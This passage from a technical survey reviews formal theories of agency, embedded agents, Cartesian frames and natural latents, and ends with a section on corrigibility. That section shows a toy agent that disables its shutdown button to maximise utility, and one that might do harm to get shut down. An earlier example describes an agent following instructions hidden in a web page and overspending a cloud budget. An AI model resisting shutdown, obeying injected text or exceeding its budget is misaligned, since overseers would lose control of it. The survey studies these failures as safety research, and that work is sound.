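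People pass this test easily, since we can tell them that their actions have new effects. A thermostat fails it because, if someone connects it to an air conditioner instead of a heater, it keeps the air conditioner running as the room gets colder. However, its designers would have built it differently if they had known how it would be connected, so Kenton and colleagues count the thermostat and the process that created it, taken together, as an agent. They say the same about a program that learned from rewards and then stopped learning, because the training process adapts but the finished program usually does not. By this standard, a chess program that takes the rules as an input is an agent if it plays well under new rules, but one that learned a single set of rules and can no longer learn is not, however well it plays.

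The definition can affect whether a system seems safe. Earlier researchers proposed a recommender system that maximises the clicks predicted by a model of the user, and argued that it would have no incentive to change the user's opinions. But if the model is learned from data on how past users responded to recommendations, the system adapts to how it influences people. If recommendations changed people's opinions in a different way, the model would predict different clicks and the system would recommend different things.

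Kenton and colleagues proved that their procedure correctly identifies every decision and every goal under five assumptions. Two of these are that agents respond optimally to every change the experimenter makes, and that only decisions adapt in the way the definition describes. The second largely builds the definition into the theorem. The theorem shows that experiments could in principle detect agents of this kind, but it is not independent evidence that these are the systems we ordinarily call agents. The procedure can make mistakes when the assumptions fail. For example, it classifies a robot and a human as a single agent if they share the same utility.

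### A score for goal-directedness

Both definitions can give a yes or no answer, although agency seems to come in degrees. MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, score how well a goal predicts a system's behaviour. Given a utility function U, they consider every level of expected utility that some policy can achieve. For each level, they take the policy that achieves it but is otherwise as random as possible, in the sense of having the highest entropy. These policies represent agents that pursue U with different degrees of competence. The score of a policy π is

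MEG_U(π) = max E_π[Σ (ln π*(D | o) − ln(1/n))]

The sum runs over the system's decisions D, where o is what the system observes before a decision and n is the number of options. The maximum is over the policies π* just described. The score compares the best prediction based on the goal with a prediction that gives every option the same probability.

Suppose a mouse sees whether the cheese is on its left or right and goes towards it 80% of the time. The best model also goes towards it 80% of the time, and the average logarithm of the probability it gives to the mouse's action is 0.8 ln 0.8 + 0.2 ln 0.2 = −0.50. For a coin flip, the average is ln 0.5 = −0.69. The mouse's score is the difference, 0.19. A mouse that always goes towards the cheese scores 0.69, the maximum for one choice between two options.

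MacDermott and colleagues proved that the score doesn't depend on the scale or zero point of the utility function. The score is never negative, and it is 0 if the system acts completely at random or if its decisions cannot affect the utility. It reaches its maximum when the system follows the only optimal policy.

Because the score adds up over decisions, it doesn't rank systems in order from thermostats to people. A chess program that chooses among 30 legal moves 40 times can score at most 40 ln 30, or about 136. If only one of "on" and "off" is right each time, a thermostat that makes 200 correct choices scores 200 ln 2, or about 139. MacDermott and colleagues interpret the score as the amount of evidence that a policy is goal-directed rather than random, and there can be plenty of such evidence even when the goal is very simple.

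| | Thermostat | Chess program | Person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is a description by goals shorter? | About the same length | Yes, if the mechanism is complicated | Yes, if the observer considers the right goals |
| Would it adapt if its actions had other effects? | No, unless we include its designers | Only if it can use new rules | Usually |
| Does a goal predict its actions better than chance? | Yes, almost perfectly | Yes | It depends on the goal |

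### Predictable optimisers

The definitions so far treat a system as more agent-like if a goal makes its behaviour easier to predict. Other researchers define agents by their unpredictability. According to *Active Inference Agency Formalization, Metrics, and Convergence Assessments* (Kapelko, 2026), a 2025 proposal by Azadi requires the Kolmogorov complexity of an agent's history to grow in proportion to time, so that no short formula can describe that history. Kapelko contrasts this with a 2024 proposal by Watson, which treats an agent as an optimiser that accepts short-term difficulties for long-term goals. The two requirements conflict because an ideal optimiser always takes the best action and is therefore predictable.

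The complexity requirement gives odd results in simple cases. A machine that prints coin flips meets it without pursuing a goal. A thermostat can also meet it if the weather is random, because a record of when the thermostat switched on contains some of that randomness. But a deterministic chess program that plays itself forever fails the requirement, because its code is a short description of every game it will play.

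Kapelko tries to remove the conflict by identifying an agent with its accumulated experience instead of its code. Predicting the agent would then require a record of everything it has experienced. But this unpredictability comes from the agent's surroundings, and a thermostat that adjusts to past temperatures would be unpredictable in the same way.

Part of the disagreement is about what we are trying to predict. When a strong chess program plays a beginner, we can predict that it will win, but usually not which moves it will make. If we could predict every move, we could play as well as it does. A perfect optimiser is fully predictable only to an observer who knows its goal and can calculate the best action.

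The theory of active inference, which comes from neuroscience, combines a drive towards the expected with a drive towards new information. In Levine's version, a goal is a probability distribution g over the observations x that the agent would like to receive, and the agent picks the policy π with the lowest value of

F(π) = Σ E[−log g(x_t)] − Σ I(z_t; x_t)

The first sum measures how surprising the agent's observations will be relative to its goal. For example, a creature whose g is concentrated on a body temperature of 37 degrees finds cold surprising and puts on a coat. The second sum is the information that the observations are expected to give about the hidden state z of the world. The goal distribution and the information term keep the agent from looking for a dark, quiet room and staying there, as it would if it only tried to make its own predictions come true. Without the information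 term, the theory amounts to maximising expected utility, with log g(x) as the utility of each observation. So active inference expresses a goal as a probability distribution over observations, but we still have to find out what the goal is.

### Agency relative to a frame

In *Agency is frame-dependent* (2025), David Abel and colleagues argue that whether a system is an agent depends on a frame, meaning a set of choices about how to describe it. All three definitions above depend on a frame in this way. If we describe the mouse on the ice using only its step and its position, leaving out the cheese, the procedure of Kenton and colleagues classifies the mouse as caring about its position for its own sake. Kenton and colleagues acknowledge that their classification of variables depends on the frame. The rock in the pipe scores 0.69 for the goal of blocking the water if we describe it as having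 two options, staying and moving, but 0 if we describe it as having only one.

Whether a system is judged to be an agent also depends on the hypotheses the observer considers. In one balloon experiment, the triangle headed for the magenta balloon but turned towards the green one before reaching it. Orseau and colleagues found overwhelming evidence that the triangle was an agent when their hypotheses included agents that could change goals. If they had included only agents with fixed goals, the evidence would have favoured a device by a factor of about a trillion.

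Orseau and colleagues consider a version of their method that puts a universal prior over all computable devices. In this version, the invariance theorem, which limits the effect of the choice of machine on Kolmogorov complexity to a constant, also limits the evidence for agency. One of the devices is a program that applies a planner to a utility function. If the planner takes c bits, describing an agent as a device takes at most about c extra bits. The odds in favour of agency therefore cannot exceed about 2^c to 1, however long we watch the system.

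The evidence against agency is also limited, because we can describe any deterministic device as an agent whose goal is to do exactly what the device does. Both limits depend on the machine. If planning takes 1,000 bits, the evidence for agency can become overwhelming, but on a machine where planning is a built-in instruction of 5 bits, the odds never exceed 32 to 1. In Solomonoff's theory of prediction, enough data eventually outweigh the constant. Here the conclusion depends on the difference in length between two descriptions, which is itself at most a constant, so more data may never settle the question.

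One can avoid these limits by also penalising programs for their running time, so that a device that imitates a planner receives a large penalty. But the theory does not penalise agents for the time they spend planning, so almost everything might now look like an agent. To compensate, Orseau and colleagues suggest reducing the weight of a utility function of length ℓ from 2^−ℓ to 2^−2ℓ. The theory provides no justification for the factor of 2 in the exponent.

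A theorem that limits frame dependence would probably need a principled restriction on frames. Kenton and colleagues recommend choosing variables that an experimenter can measure and change, and whose values do not logically exclude one another. This rules out some strange descriptions but leaves open how detailed a description should be, which they note may determine whether the procedure finds any agents.

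### What competent behaviour reveals

An agent that adapts well to changes in its environment seems to need some knowledge of how that environment works. Jonathan Richens and Tom Everitt proved a version of this claim in *Robust agents learn causal world models* (2024). They consider an agent that makes a decision in an environment described by a causal graph. An experimenter can change how any variable behaves or hide some of the agent's observations. The experimenter tells the agent about each change. The agent's regret is the highest possible expected utility minus the expected utility of its policy.

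In Levine's statement of the theorem, an agent's policy determines an approximate causal model of everything in the environment that affects its utility if the agent's regret is at most δ after every such change. The model's error is at most γ(δ), which grows in proportion to δ when δ is small. If the agent has no regret (δ = 0), its policy determines the causal graph and all the probabilities exactly. The theorem assumes that we know the agent's utility function and that the agent's decision does not influence the other variables that affect its utility. It also excludes a few environments in which effects cancel exactly or options are exactly tied.

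The proof shows how to extract the model from the agent's choices. Suppose the agent treats patients whose infection is either bacterial or viral, but cannot tell which. One drug cures every bacterial infection, another cures every viral one, and the agent gets 1 point per cure. To find r, the natural probability that an infection is bacterial, we tell the agent that we will make the infection viral with probability q and otherwise leave it alone. The infection is then bacterial with probability (1 − q)r, so the agent should switch to the antiviral drug when this falls below 0.5. If it switches at q = 0.375, then 0.625r = 0.5, and r is 0.8.

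Richens and Everitt's algorithm finds the switching point by trying many random values of q. It repeats this with other pairs of changes to find the other probabilities and the arrows in the graph. In the example, an agent with a regret of up to 0.01 might switch slightly too early or too late, so our estimate of r would be between 0.792 and 0.808. Doubling the regret roughly doubles the possible error.

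The theorem applies only to agents that do well after every change in a very large class. This excludes a chess program that can play only chess, and a thermostat that fails when someone replaces the heater. The theorem also doesn't show that the agent contains anything we would recognise as a model, since an enormous table listing the right response to every change would determine the same probabilities. The method also needs an unlimited number of exact answers about the agent's policy. Levine lists the number of observed actions that would be enough as an open problem.

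In 2025 Richens, Everitt and Abel proved a related theorem about tasks with many steps. According to Levine, if an agent can pursue a large enough variety of goals, its policy determines the probability that each action moves the environment from one state to another. When the goals are sequences of n smaller goals, the error in each probability is at most of order 1/√n, even if the agent usually fails.

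An example shows how choices between goals can reveal a probability, and why the error might shrink at this rate. Suppose a lever opens a door with an unknown probability p, and the agent must aim either for at most k openings in n pulls or for more than k. A competent agent chooses the lower target when k is well above pn and the higher one when k is well below it. Dividing the value of k at which it switches by n therefore gives an estimate of p. If p is 0.5, the number of openings in 100 pulls typically varies by about 5. If the agent switches 5 openings too early or too late, the estimate is wrong by 0.05. With 10,000 pulls, the typical variation is 50, and an error of that size in the switching point makes the estimate wrong by 0.005.

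### Why behaviour doesn't reveal goals

In the infection example, we had to know what the agent valued. If it valued curing a bacterial infection twice as much as curing a viral one, it would switch drugs when the probability of a bacterial infection fell to one third. Switching at q = 0.375 would then mean that r is about 0.53 instead of 0.8. The same choices therefore fit different combinations of goals and models.

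The problem remains even if we know exactly how the environment works. Stuart Armstrong and Sören Mindermann showed in 2018 that we can't infer a system's goals from its behaviour without assuming something about how it turns goals into actions. Call a rule that turns a reward function R into a policy a planner. Suppose we know a system's entire policy π, and that a rational planner p produces it from R, so p(R) = π. At least two other explanations fit equally well:

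- An anti-rational planner, which does whatever p would do for the opposite reward, has the reward function −R.
- A planner that produces π whatever the reward function has no goal at all.

A chess program that plays well may be trying to win and good at it, trying to lose and terrible at it, or making its moves without any goal. We cannot tell which by watching more games, because all three explanations predict the same moves in every position.

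We can't choose among the three explanations by simplicity, because they are about equally simple. Adding two minus signs to a program for the rational planner and its reward gives a program for the anti-rational explanation. The explanation without a goal needs only a description of π, which we can always get by running p on R. The shortest description of the goal-free explanation is therefore at most slightly longer than that of the rational one, and may be shorter.

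The measures of agency have the same difficulty. MacDermott and colleagues note that a policy that gets the worst possible result can score as high as one that gets the best. For example, a mouse that always runs away from the cheese scores 0.69 for the goal of getting it. They suggest making the score negative when a system does worse than chance, but this assumes that systems usually succeed at what they try. Orseau and colleagues allow an agent's error rate ε to be anything from 0 to 1, so when there are only two options, a system that always takes the worse one fits the goal exactly as well as one that always takes the better one.

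The necessary assumption is easy to make about a chess program, because we know why people built it. It is harder to make about people, because they often make mistakes. Someone who keeps smoking may want to smoke or may be failing to stop, and we usually decide which by asking them or from what we know about addiction. The world-model theorems do not conflict with the impossibility result, because they assume that the agent is competent and that we know its utility function.

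### Groups as agents

We can also describe a group in terms of goals, as when we say that a company is pursuing a new strategy. In *Causal Foundations of Collective Agency*, Jørgensen, Weichwald and Hammond (2026) count a group as an agent if treating it as one correctly predicts what it does. They first define an individual agent relative to a utility function and a standard of rationality, such as always choosing a best response. A variable is an agent if its mechanism meets that standard no matter how the other mechanisms are set.

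Every variable meets this definition for a constant utility function, because every action is then a best response. Jørgensen and colleagues therefore call an agent non-trivial only if its policy differs between at least two settings of the other mechanisms.

We can extend the definition of an agent from individuals to groups by comparing a detailed causal model with a simpler one that combines several variables into one. The simpler model is a valid abstraction if two calculations always give the same result. In the first, we change something in the detailed model, work out what happens, and translate the result into the simpler model's terms. In the second, we translate the change first and work out the result in the simpler model. A group is a collective agent if the variable that represents it in a valid abstraction is an agent.

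A common design for learning programs has two parts, an actor and a critic. The actor chooses the action that the critic rates highest, and the critic tries to predict rewards accurately. Neither part tries to obtain reward, but Kenton and colleagues suggested that the whole system could be modelled as a single agent that does. Jørgensen and colleagues later proved for a simple one-step case that this is a valid abstraction.

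Conversely, they proved that if no member of a group would change its policy in response to changes in the other mechanisms, the group is not a non-trivial agent in any valid abstraction that meets two conditions. Every setting of the detailed mechanisms that the simpler model needs must be available, and the different situations in which the group acts must remain distinct. Under these conditions, describing a group at a higher level cannot make it an adaptive agent if its parts never adapt.

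In a simulation, 1,000 citizens of five countries voted on how much their countries should pollute. The researchers changed the citizens' preferences and tried to predict the new pollution levels by treating each country as one agent. As a baseline, they predicted that nothing would change. When countries used the median vote, treating them as agents reduced the error by 88.6%. With a Vickrey-Clarke-Groves mechanism, in which voters pay for the costs that their votes impose on others, the reduction was 95%. When a randomly chosen citizen decided for each country, the predictions were 9.3% worse than the baseline. This suggests that the way a group makes decisions affects how much it resembles an agent. However, a neural network translated the citizens' preferences into those of a country, so the poor predictions under random choice may be partly due to the difficulty of learning that translation.

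Whether a group is an agent can also depend on the standard of rationality used. Jørgensen and colleagues describe a group that is not a collective agent if agents must always choose best responses, but is one under another standard.

### Agency as an abstraction for computer science

Engineers who build AI agents need a concept of agency for practical reasons. Foster (2026), in *Agency as a New Organizing Abstraction for Computer Science*, argues that agency could organise part of the field, much as the concept of a process organises operating systems. A process executes a program that somebody wrote in advance, whereas an agent works out what to do while it runs. Foster describes an agent by four components (G, Π, M, E):

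- G specifies the goal, which may be incomplete or change over time.
- Π is a policy generator, which determines courses of action from the goal, observations, memory and available tools.
- M is a memory that lasts from one interaction to the next.
- E contains the actions the agent can take and the observations it can receive.

This description excludes a language model that keeps no memory between interactions, a robot that follows a fixed path, and a thermostat, whose response to each temperature is fixed in advance. A chess program that searches for moves is harder to classify. Foster describes a continuum from fixed procedures, through planners, to systems that generate their behaviour without a complete model of the task. The chess program is a planner because its programmers gave it the complete rules of the game.

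Foster calls the four components "a conceptual decomposition, not a formal computational model". The proposal does not specify exactly what inputs Π takes, how to represent a history, or when a goal counts as achieved, so nobody can yet prove theorems about agents in this sense. The distinction between executing a policy and generating one also needs more work. A neural network that no longer learns already has a policy in the mathematical sense. Foster accepts that such a network is a fixed function and bases the distinction on whether designers had to specify the relevant behaviour or a model of the task beforehand. Two systems with the same policy could then differ in whether they are agents.

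Foster's examples show what engineers would want from a formal model. An agent that monitors a cloud service may respond to a fault by renting more computers, and its owner may discover the cost only after it exceeds the budget. An agent that reads a web page may follow instructions hidden in it as if they came from the agent's owner. To rule out the second failure, a formal model would have to specify which observations may change the agent's goal and which may change only its beliefs about how to achieve that goal.

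## The boundary between agent and world, and the concepts an agent uses

The definitions of agency in the previous section depend on where we draw the line between an agent and its environment, and on which variables we use to describe them. Most formal models take both as given. *Agents Over Cartesian World Models*, for example, starts with sets of possible actions, observations, environment states and internal states of the agent. The environment affects what the agent observes, the observation affects its internal state, the internal state affects its action, and the action affects the environment. Such a model can distinguish an agent that wants many paperclips in the universe from a game-playing agent that only wants to see a high score on a screen, because environment states and observations belong to different sets. Researchers call these models Cartesian or dualistic, after René Descartes,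 who held that mind and matter are separate substances.

### An agent inside its world

Demski and Garrabrant use two characters to explain what an embedded agent is. Alexei plays a video game that he sees only through the screen and affects only through the controller, and he can hold every possible version of the game in his mind. Emmy is an embedded agent because she lives in the world she is trying to change and is made of the same material as everything else in it.

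Emmy has no clearly marked inputs and outputs. If she is a robot, her camera, its cable and her processor are all physical objects that she could replace and other things could damage. If a second robot runs the same program and has had the same experiences, it is unclear whether her decision moves one robot or both.

Emmy has no complete list of variables either. A complete description of the world would include a complete description of Emmy, which would have to be as big as she is. She therefore has to use simplified models of the world, in terms of tables and chairs instead of atoms. She may need several at different levels of detail, and these may contradict one another.

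This undermines the usual guarantees for learning, which assume that one of the agent's hypotheses is true. Suppose an agent believes that a coin lands heads either 40% or 60% of the time, but the coin is actually fair. Each head multiplies the odds in favour of 60% by 1.5, and each tail divides them by 1.5. If heads are ahead by 100 after 10,000 flips, which is not unusual, the odds are more than 10^17 to 1. Tails will eventually lead by as much, and the agent will then be just as certain of the other false hypothesis. Its belief will keep switching between the two, although the probability it gives to heads is always within ten percentage points of the true value.

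An embedded agent's beliefs are part of the world, so they can change what they describe, and a larger memory would not prevent this. Demski and Garrabrant give the example of someone mapping a road that is still under construction, when the builders will see the map and build the road differently. No map that the person could draw would be accurate.

### AIXI outside its own hypotheses

AIXI, the ideal agent that plans with a universal prior, is dualistic in this sense. Its hypotheses are the environments whose probabilities a program can approximate from below, with estimates that rise towards the true value. AIXI's own behaviour is harder to compute, because choosing between two actions requires determining which has the higher expected reward. A program whose estimates keep changing may never settle which action that is. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) points out that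 if an AIXI agent's environment contains another AIXI agent, the true environment is not among the first agent's hypotheses.

Wyeth and Hutter (2025), in *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, analysed the most direct repair, which is to use a universal prior over the whole history of actions and percepts. They call the resulting agent joint AIXI. Ordinary AIXI's hypotheses take its actions as inputs and predict only percepts, so only percepts change their weights. Joint AIXI's hypotheses also predict its actions. Suppose two hypotheses have equal weights, but one gave the agent's latest action a probability of 0.9 and the other gave it 0.1. After the action, the first hypothesis has nine times the weight of the second, before the agent sees the next percept. Joint AIXI therefore treats its own actions as evidence about the world, which makes it a kind of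 evidential decision theorist.

Wyeth and Hutter tested this agent on a very simple environment, in which the action is 0 or 1 and the percept, which is also the reward, copies the action. They proved that for some sequence of actions, the probability joint AIXI gives to the correct percept keeps falling below some fixed level less than 1, so the probability it gives to the whole sequence of percepts shrinks to zero. Ordinary AIXI's prior gives the same sequence at least a fixed positive probability, because copying the action takes only a short program.

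The failure occurs because some programs in the universal prior print a few symbols and then nothing more, so the probabilities that the next symbol is 0 or 1 add up to less than 1. Wyeth and Hutter showed that if these probabilities are rescaled to add up to 1, the agent eventually predicts every deterministic environment correctly, whatever actions it takes. It follows that in the copying environment joint AIXI keeps predicting that the sequence may end, rather than coming to predict the wrong percept.

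The proof lets an adversary pick the actions, and no program can generate the harmful sequence of actions. Joint AIXI would pick its own actions and might never produce such a sequence, so nobody knows whether it would learn to act well in practice. Nobody has settled whether the rescaled version can learn environments that involve chance either, though Wyeth and Hutter think it probably can't.

They prefer the version of AIXI that uses a reflective oracle, since this agent is no harder to compute than the environments it considers. But the agent still has unlimited computation, so it is unclear how it would reason about improving itself. In 2012, Laurent Orseau and Mark Ring went much further and modelled an agent as nothing but some bits on the tape of the machine that computes the universe. Wyeth and Hutter doubt that this is a useful theory of intelligence, because it assumes so little.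 Demski and Garrabrant object that the theory still measures the agent from the viewpoint of a designer outside the universe.

### Several frames for one world

Garrabrant, Herrmann and Lopez-Wild (2021), in *Cartesian Frames*, study the line between agent and environment directly. A Cartesian frame over a set W of possible worlds consists of a set A of options for the agent, a set E of options for the environment, and a function that gives the world a · e resulting from each pair. In an example from Garrabrant's slides *Cartesian Frames* (2020), an agent decides whether to carry an umbrella without knowing the weather:

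| | Rain | Sun |
|---|---|---|
| Umbrella | umbrella in the rain | umbrella in the sun |
| None | no umbrella in the rain | no umbrella in the sun |

The rows are the agent's options, the columns are the environment's, and the entries are the four possible worlds. We can identify a property, such as "it rains", with the set S of worlds that have it. The frame then determines what the agent can do and know:

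- The agent can ensure S if some row lies entirely inside S, and prevent S if some row lies entirely outside it.
- The agent controls S if it can both ensure and prevent it.
- The agent observes S if, for any two options, it has an option that leads to the same world as the first option whenever the result is in S, and to the same world as the second whenever it is not.

This agent controls whether it has an umbrella, and it observes only properties that hold in every world or in none. If it sees the weather before deciding, it can also choose to carry the umbrella only in the rain or only in the sun. It then observes whether it rains, and it now also controls whether it has the umbrella exactly when it rains.

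An agent never controls a property that it observes, as long as the environment has at least one option. Suppose an agent that can choose "umbrella" or "none" could also observe whether it has an umbrella. It would then have an option that works like "none" if it has an umbrella and like "umbrella" if it doesn't. If it chose that option, it would have an umbrella exactly when it had none, which is impossible.

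The definitions can have surprising consequences. Garrabrant adds a third column, in which a meteor strikes before the agent is born. Since every row now includes the meteor, the agent no longer controls anything, although it can still ensure that it has an umbrella if no meteor strikes. The agent also counts as observing whether the meteor strikes, because all its options have the same outcome in that column.

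We can draw the line between agent and environment differently without changing the four worlds. If we swap the rows and columns, the weather becomes the agent and controls whether it rains. If we put all four worlds in one column, the agent chooses both the weather and the umbrella. If we put them in one row, the agent is a bystander with only one option. According to *Introduction to Cartesian Frames*, a frame is a way of carving up the world, not a basic feature of it. The theory doesn't favour the person with the umbrella over the weather as the agent. It assumes that whatever occupies the rows can choose freely, and it leaves out probabilities and what the agent actually does.

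What an agent controls also depends on how much detail we use to describe the worlds. Suppose we describe each world only by whether the person is wet or dry. The umbrella row becomes dry and dry, and the other row becomes wet and dry. The person can still ensure that they stay dry but can't prevent it, because the sun may shine, so they no longer control anything. Garrabrant, Herrmann and Lopez-Wild hope that moving between levels of detail will help with Savage's problem of how a decision in a small world relates to one in a larger world.

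The theory also describes how one agent can be part of another. A driver who has promised not to take a certain road is a subagent of the driver before the promise, with fewer options in the same environment. A player is a subagent of a team, and from the player's point of view the other members belong to the environment. Garrabrant, Herrmann and Lopez-Wild proved that every case of subagency combines these two kinds. The larger agent first gives up some options, and then part of its remaining choice moves into the environment.

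### Markov blankets

One might hope to find the boundary in the statistics of a system instead of choosing it. A set of variables B is a Markov blanket between the variables I and O if I and O are independent once we know B:

P(I, O | B) = P(I | B) P(O | B)

The neuroscientist Karl Friston and other researchers in active inference have proposed that such blankets mark the boundaries of living things and agents. On this proposal, the variable I describes the inside of the agent and O describes the world outside. B contains the sensory states through which the world affects the inside and the active states through which the inside affects the world. A cell's blanket, for example, would be its membrane.

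But Markov blankets are very common. In a row of ten dominoes, once we know whether the fifth one fell, learning whether the first four fell doesn't help us predict the last five. The same is true of every domino except the two at the ends. So the row has eight of these Markov blankets, but it contains nothing we would call an agent.

Jelle Bruineberg and colleagues made a more general criticism in 2022. Judea Pearl had introduced Markov blankets as a property of statistical models, which researchers can use to identify the variables they can ignore when predicting others. Friston treats the blankets as physical boundaries in the world. Bruineberg and colleagues argue that the mathematics supports only Pearl's use, and that treating a blanket in a model as a boundary in the world requires further philosophical assumptions.

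Whether the fifth domino is a Markov blanket depends on the variables in the model. Suppose we record when each of the other dominoes fell, but only whether the fifth did. The fifth then no longer separates the two sides, even though the row is the same, because an early fall on one side still goes with an early fall on the other. Like Cartesian frames, Markov blankets can describe a boundary exactly, but only after somebody has chosen the variables.

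### Goals that outlive a theory

The choice of variables also affects what an agent wants. Suppose an agent's goal is for two bells, one on Earth and one on Mars, to ring at the same moment. In Newton's physics, whether they do is the same for all observers. The agent then learns relativity, in which two distant events can be simultaneous for one observer but not for another moving relative to the first. Its utility function assigns numbers to states of the old theory that don't exist in the new one. The agent could aim for "the same moment as judged from Earth" or "as judged from Mars", but these are different goals, and the original goal does not determine which to choose.

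In 2011 Peter de Blanc called this an ontological crisis. An ontology here means the things and states that a model of the world contains. An agent that replaces its ontology needs a way to translate its goal into the new one before it can plan again, and the new theory's better predictions do not provide one.

Demski and Garrabrant note that people often keep their values through such changes. Almost everything people care about belongs to high-level models, so someone who values a table can still value it after learning about atoms and quarks. An agent might therefore avoid many crises if its goals used only concepts that a better theory would keep, but this requires some account of which concepts those are.

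### Natural latents

Two theories that make the same predictions can use completely different concepts, as the philosopher W. V. Quine emphasised. In practice, though, people's concepts seem to agree well. A baby can learn a new word from a handful of examples, which would be impossible if it had to consider every conceivable meaning. In *Natural Latents*, Wentworth and Lorell (2025) looked for conditions that guarantee such agreement.

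They represent a concept as a latent variable, one that a model uses to explain observations but that nobody observes directly. Let X₁ and X₂ be two observations. A latent variable Λ is natural if it meets two conditions:

- Mediation: X₁ and X₂ are independent given Λ, so Λ accounts for everything they have in common.
- Redundancy: X₁ alone determines Λ, and so does X₂ alone.

Their standard example is the temperature of a gas in equilibrium. We can determine the temperature from either X₁ or X₂, the detailed states of two distant portions of the gas. Once we know the temperature, neither state gives us any more information about the other.

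As another example, suppose a coin lands heads either 30% or 70% of the time, and somebody flips it in two batches of 1,000. The batches are independent given the bias, and either batch is enough to determine the bias almost with certainty. The bias therefore satisfies the conditions for a natural latent, up to a tiny error.

Wentworth and Lorell use a harder version, in which the bias is equally likely to be any number between 0 and 1. The bias still mediates perfectly, but an estimate from 1,000 flips can easily be wrong by two or three percentage points, so neither batch determines it. The median of a batch, which shows whether heads or tails were in the majority, is nearly redundant, since the two batches have different medians only about 2% of the time. But the median does not mediate. If the first batch has 900 heads, we should expect about 900 in the second, and we could not predict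 this if we knew only that heads were in the majority.

Their first theorem is that any latent that mediates between the observations determines any latent that is redundant across them. This holds because the mediator contains all the information the batches share, including any redundant variable. The bias therefore nearly determines the median. In the exact case, a natural latent is the smallest possible mediator, because every other mediator contains all its information. It is also the largest redundant variable.

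The translation theorem follows from this. Suppose Alice and Bob each have a model of the observations, with latents Λ_A and Λ_B. The theorem makes three assumptions:

1. Their models give the same probabilities to X₁ and X₂.
2. They divide what they observe into X₁ and X₂ in the same way.
3. Each of their latents mediates between X₁ and X₂.

Alice can then be sure that Λ_A is a function of Λ_B, whichever latent Bob uses, if and only if Λ_A is natural. The "if" part is the first theorem. For the "only if" part, Bob could use X₁ as his latent, since X₁ trivially mediates between X₁ and X₂, so Alice's latent must be a function of X₁. Bob could also use X₂, so Alice's latent must be a function of X₂ too, and is therefore redundant. When the conditions hold only approximately, Bob's latent leaves at most a small amount of uncertainty about Alice's.

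Natural latents capture one important part of the ordinary notion of a concept, that different people can share it because there is evidence for it in many places. They do not cover everything we can think about. For example, we can have a concept of a secret that left only one trace, but such a secret is not redundant. Many sets of observations have no natural latent. An exact one exists only if each observation alone reveals the same fact, and that fact accounts for everything the observations have in common.

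The assumptions limit how useful the theorem is to an agent in an ontological crisis. A new theory usually replaces an old one because it predicts something different, which violates the first assumption. The theorem can still apply to the observations on which both theories agree. It might show that "at the same moment" carries over to the new theory for two bells in one town, where the theories hardly differ, but not for bells on two planets.

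How the observations are divided also matters. If X₁ and X₂ were single molecules instead of large portions of gas, neither would reveal the temperature, and the temperature would no longer be natural. Wentworth and Lorell therefore replace a choice of concepts with a choice of observations. This still depends on a frame, but different agents may find it easier to agree on the observations.

### Condensation

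Sam Eisenstat's 2025 theory of condensation has a similar aim. *Research directions in condensation* describes it as a mathematical theory of how to organise descriptions of the world into conceptual parts. Abram Demski's review, *Condensation*, contrasts it with Claude Shannon's information theory, which studies how to encode data when one has to encode all of it. *Condensation and relevance* explains the name by saying that compression mashes all the information together, while condensation also sorts it into separate droplets, so that one can answer a typical question from just a few.

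The coin with two possible biases shows why this sorting might produce concepts. Suppose both biases are equally likely, and we want to store the two batches so that someone can later look up the first batch, the second or both. Recording the bias takes 1 bit. Once we know the bias, each batch takes about 881 more. The table shows roughly how many bits one has to read for each request:

| How we store the data | First batch | Second batch | Both |
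|---|---|---|---|
| Everything in one file | 1,764 | 1,764 | 1,764 |
| One file for each batch | 882 | 882 | 1,765 |
| A file for the bias, and one for the rest of each batch | 882 | 882 | 1,764 |

Only the last method uses the fewest possible bits for every request. With the single file, people have to read data they don't need, and the two separate files store the bias twice. The best way to organise the data is therefore to put the bias in its own file, which here contains the natural latent.

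Eisenstat's main result on this point is an objectivity theorem. *Elementary condensation* summarises it as the claim that there is roughly a right answer to what the concepts in some data are, and that any two agents that divide up the data well enough will agree on it. Levine presents natural latents and condensation as two approaches to the question of whether an alien mind could divide the world into concepts that ours cannot express.

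Condensation captures more of how people use concepts than natural latents do. A natural latent must appear in every observation under consideration, but many ordinary concepts are relevant only to some questions. The season, for example, helps to predict the weather, the harvest and what people wear, but not the result of a chess game. Condensation can accommodate such concepts because it sorts information by the questions it helps to answer. The resulting concepts still depend on which data and questions one starts with. With only one question about the coin, there would be no reason to store its bias separately.

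In both theories, concepts come from the information that different observations share. This works well for temperature and the bias of a coin, where the concept summarises a pattern that exists whether or not anyone cares about it. It works less well for "chair", because a beanbag and a throne have little in common except that people sit on them. An agent that never sits down might therefore predict everything it observes without grouping the two.

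## Corrigibility, or accepting correction

People define corrigibility by its use, as they do "chair". A system is corrigible if it accepts correction or shutdown by the people responsible for it and does not undermine their attempts. Designers of AI systems want this property because they seldom get a complicated goal right the first time and need to be able to fix the system when they notice a mistake. An agent that maximises expected utility usually has a reason to stop them. Whatever its goal, it will probably achieve more of it by continuing to run with that goal, even if it knows that its designers meant to give it a different one.

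Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues (2015), in *Corrigibility*, listed what a corrigible system must do at the least:

1. It tolerates, and preferably assists, its programmers' attempts to alter it or turn it off.
2. It does not try to manipulate or deceive them.
3. It tends to repair safety measures such as shutdown buttons if they break, or at least reports the damage.
4. It preserves the programmers' ability to correct it or shut it down, even as it modifies itself or builds new systems.

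*Corrigibility in AI systems*, a research proposal from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), instead defines corrigible agents by their motives, as having no incentives to manipulate, resist or deceive their operators. This definition is weaker in one respect, because an agent with no incentive to resist may also have no incentive to repair a broken shutdown button.

Soares and colleagues then considered the simplest case, an agent with a shutdown button, but did not find a utility function that met all their requirements. The agent should shut down when someone presses the button, have no reason to prevent or cause a press, build other machines only if they also obey the button, and otherwise maximise its ordinary utility.

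### Compensating an agent for shutdown

Suppose an agent gets a utility of 10 from completing a task and 0 from shutting down. Its operators will press the shutdown button with probability 0.5, and the agent can disable the button by giving up 1 unit of utility. It expects 5 if it leaves the button alone and 9 if it disables it, so it disables it. Making shutdown more attractive can easily go too far. If shutdown were worth 20, the agent would expect 15 from leaving the button alone and 19 from giving up 1 unit to make sure that somebody presses it. Soares and colleagues warn that such an agent might deliberately do harm to get people to press the button.

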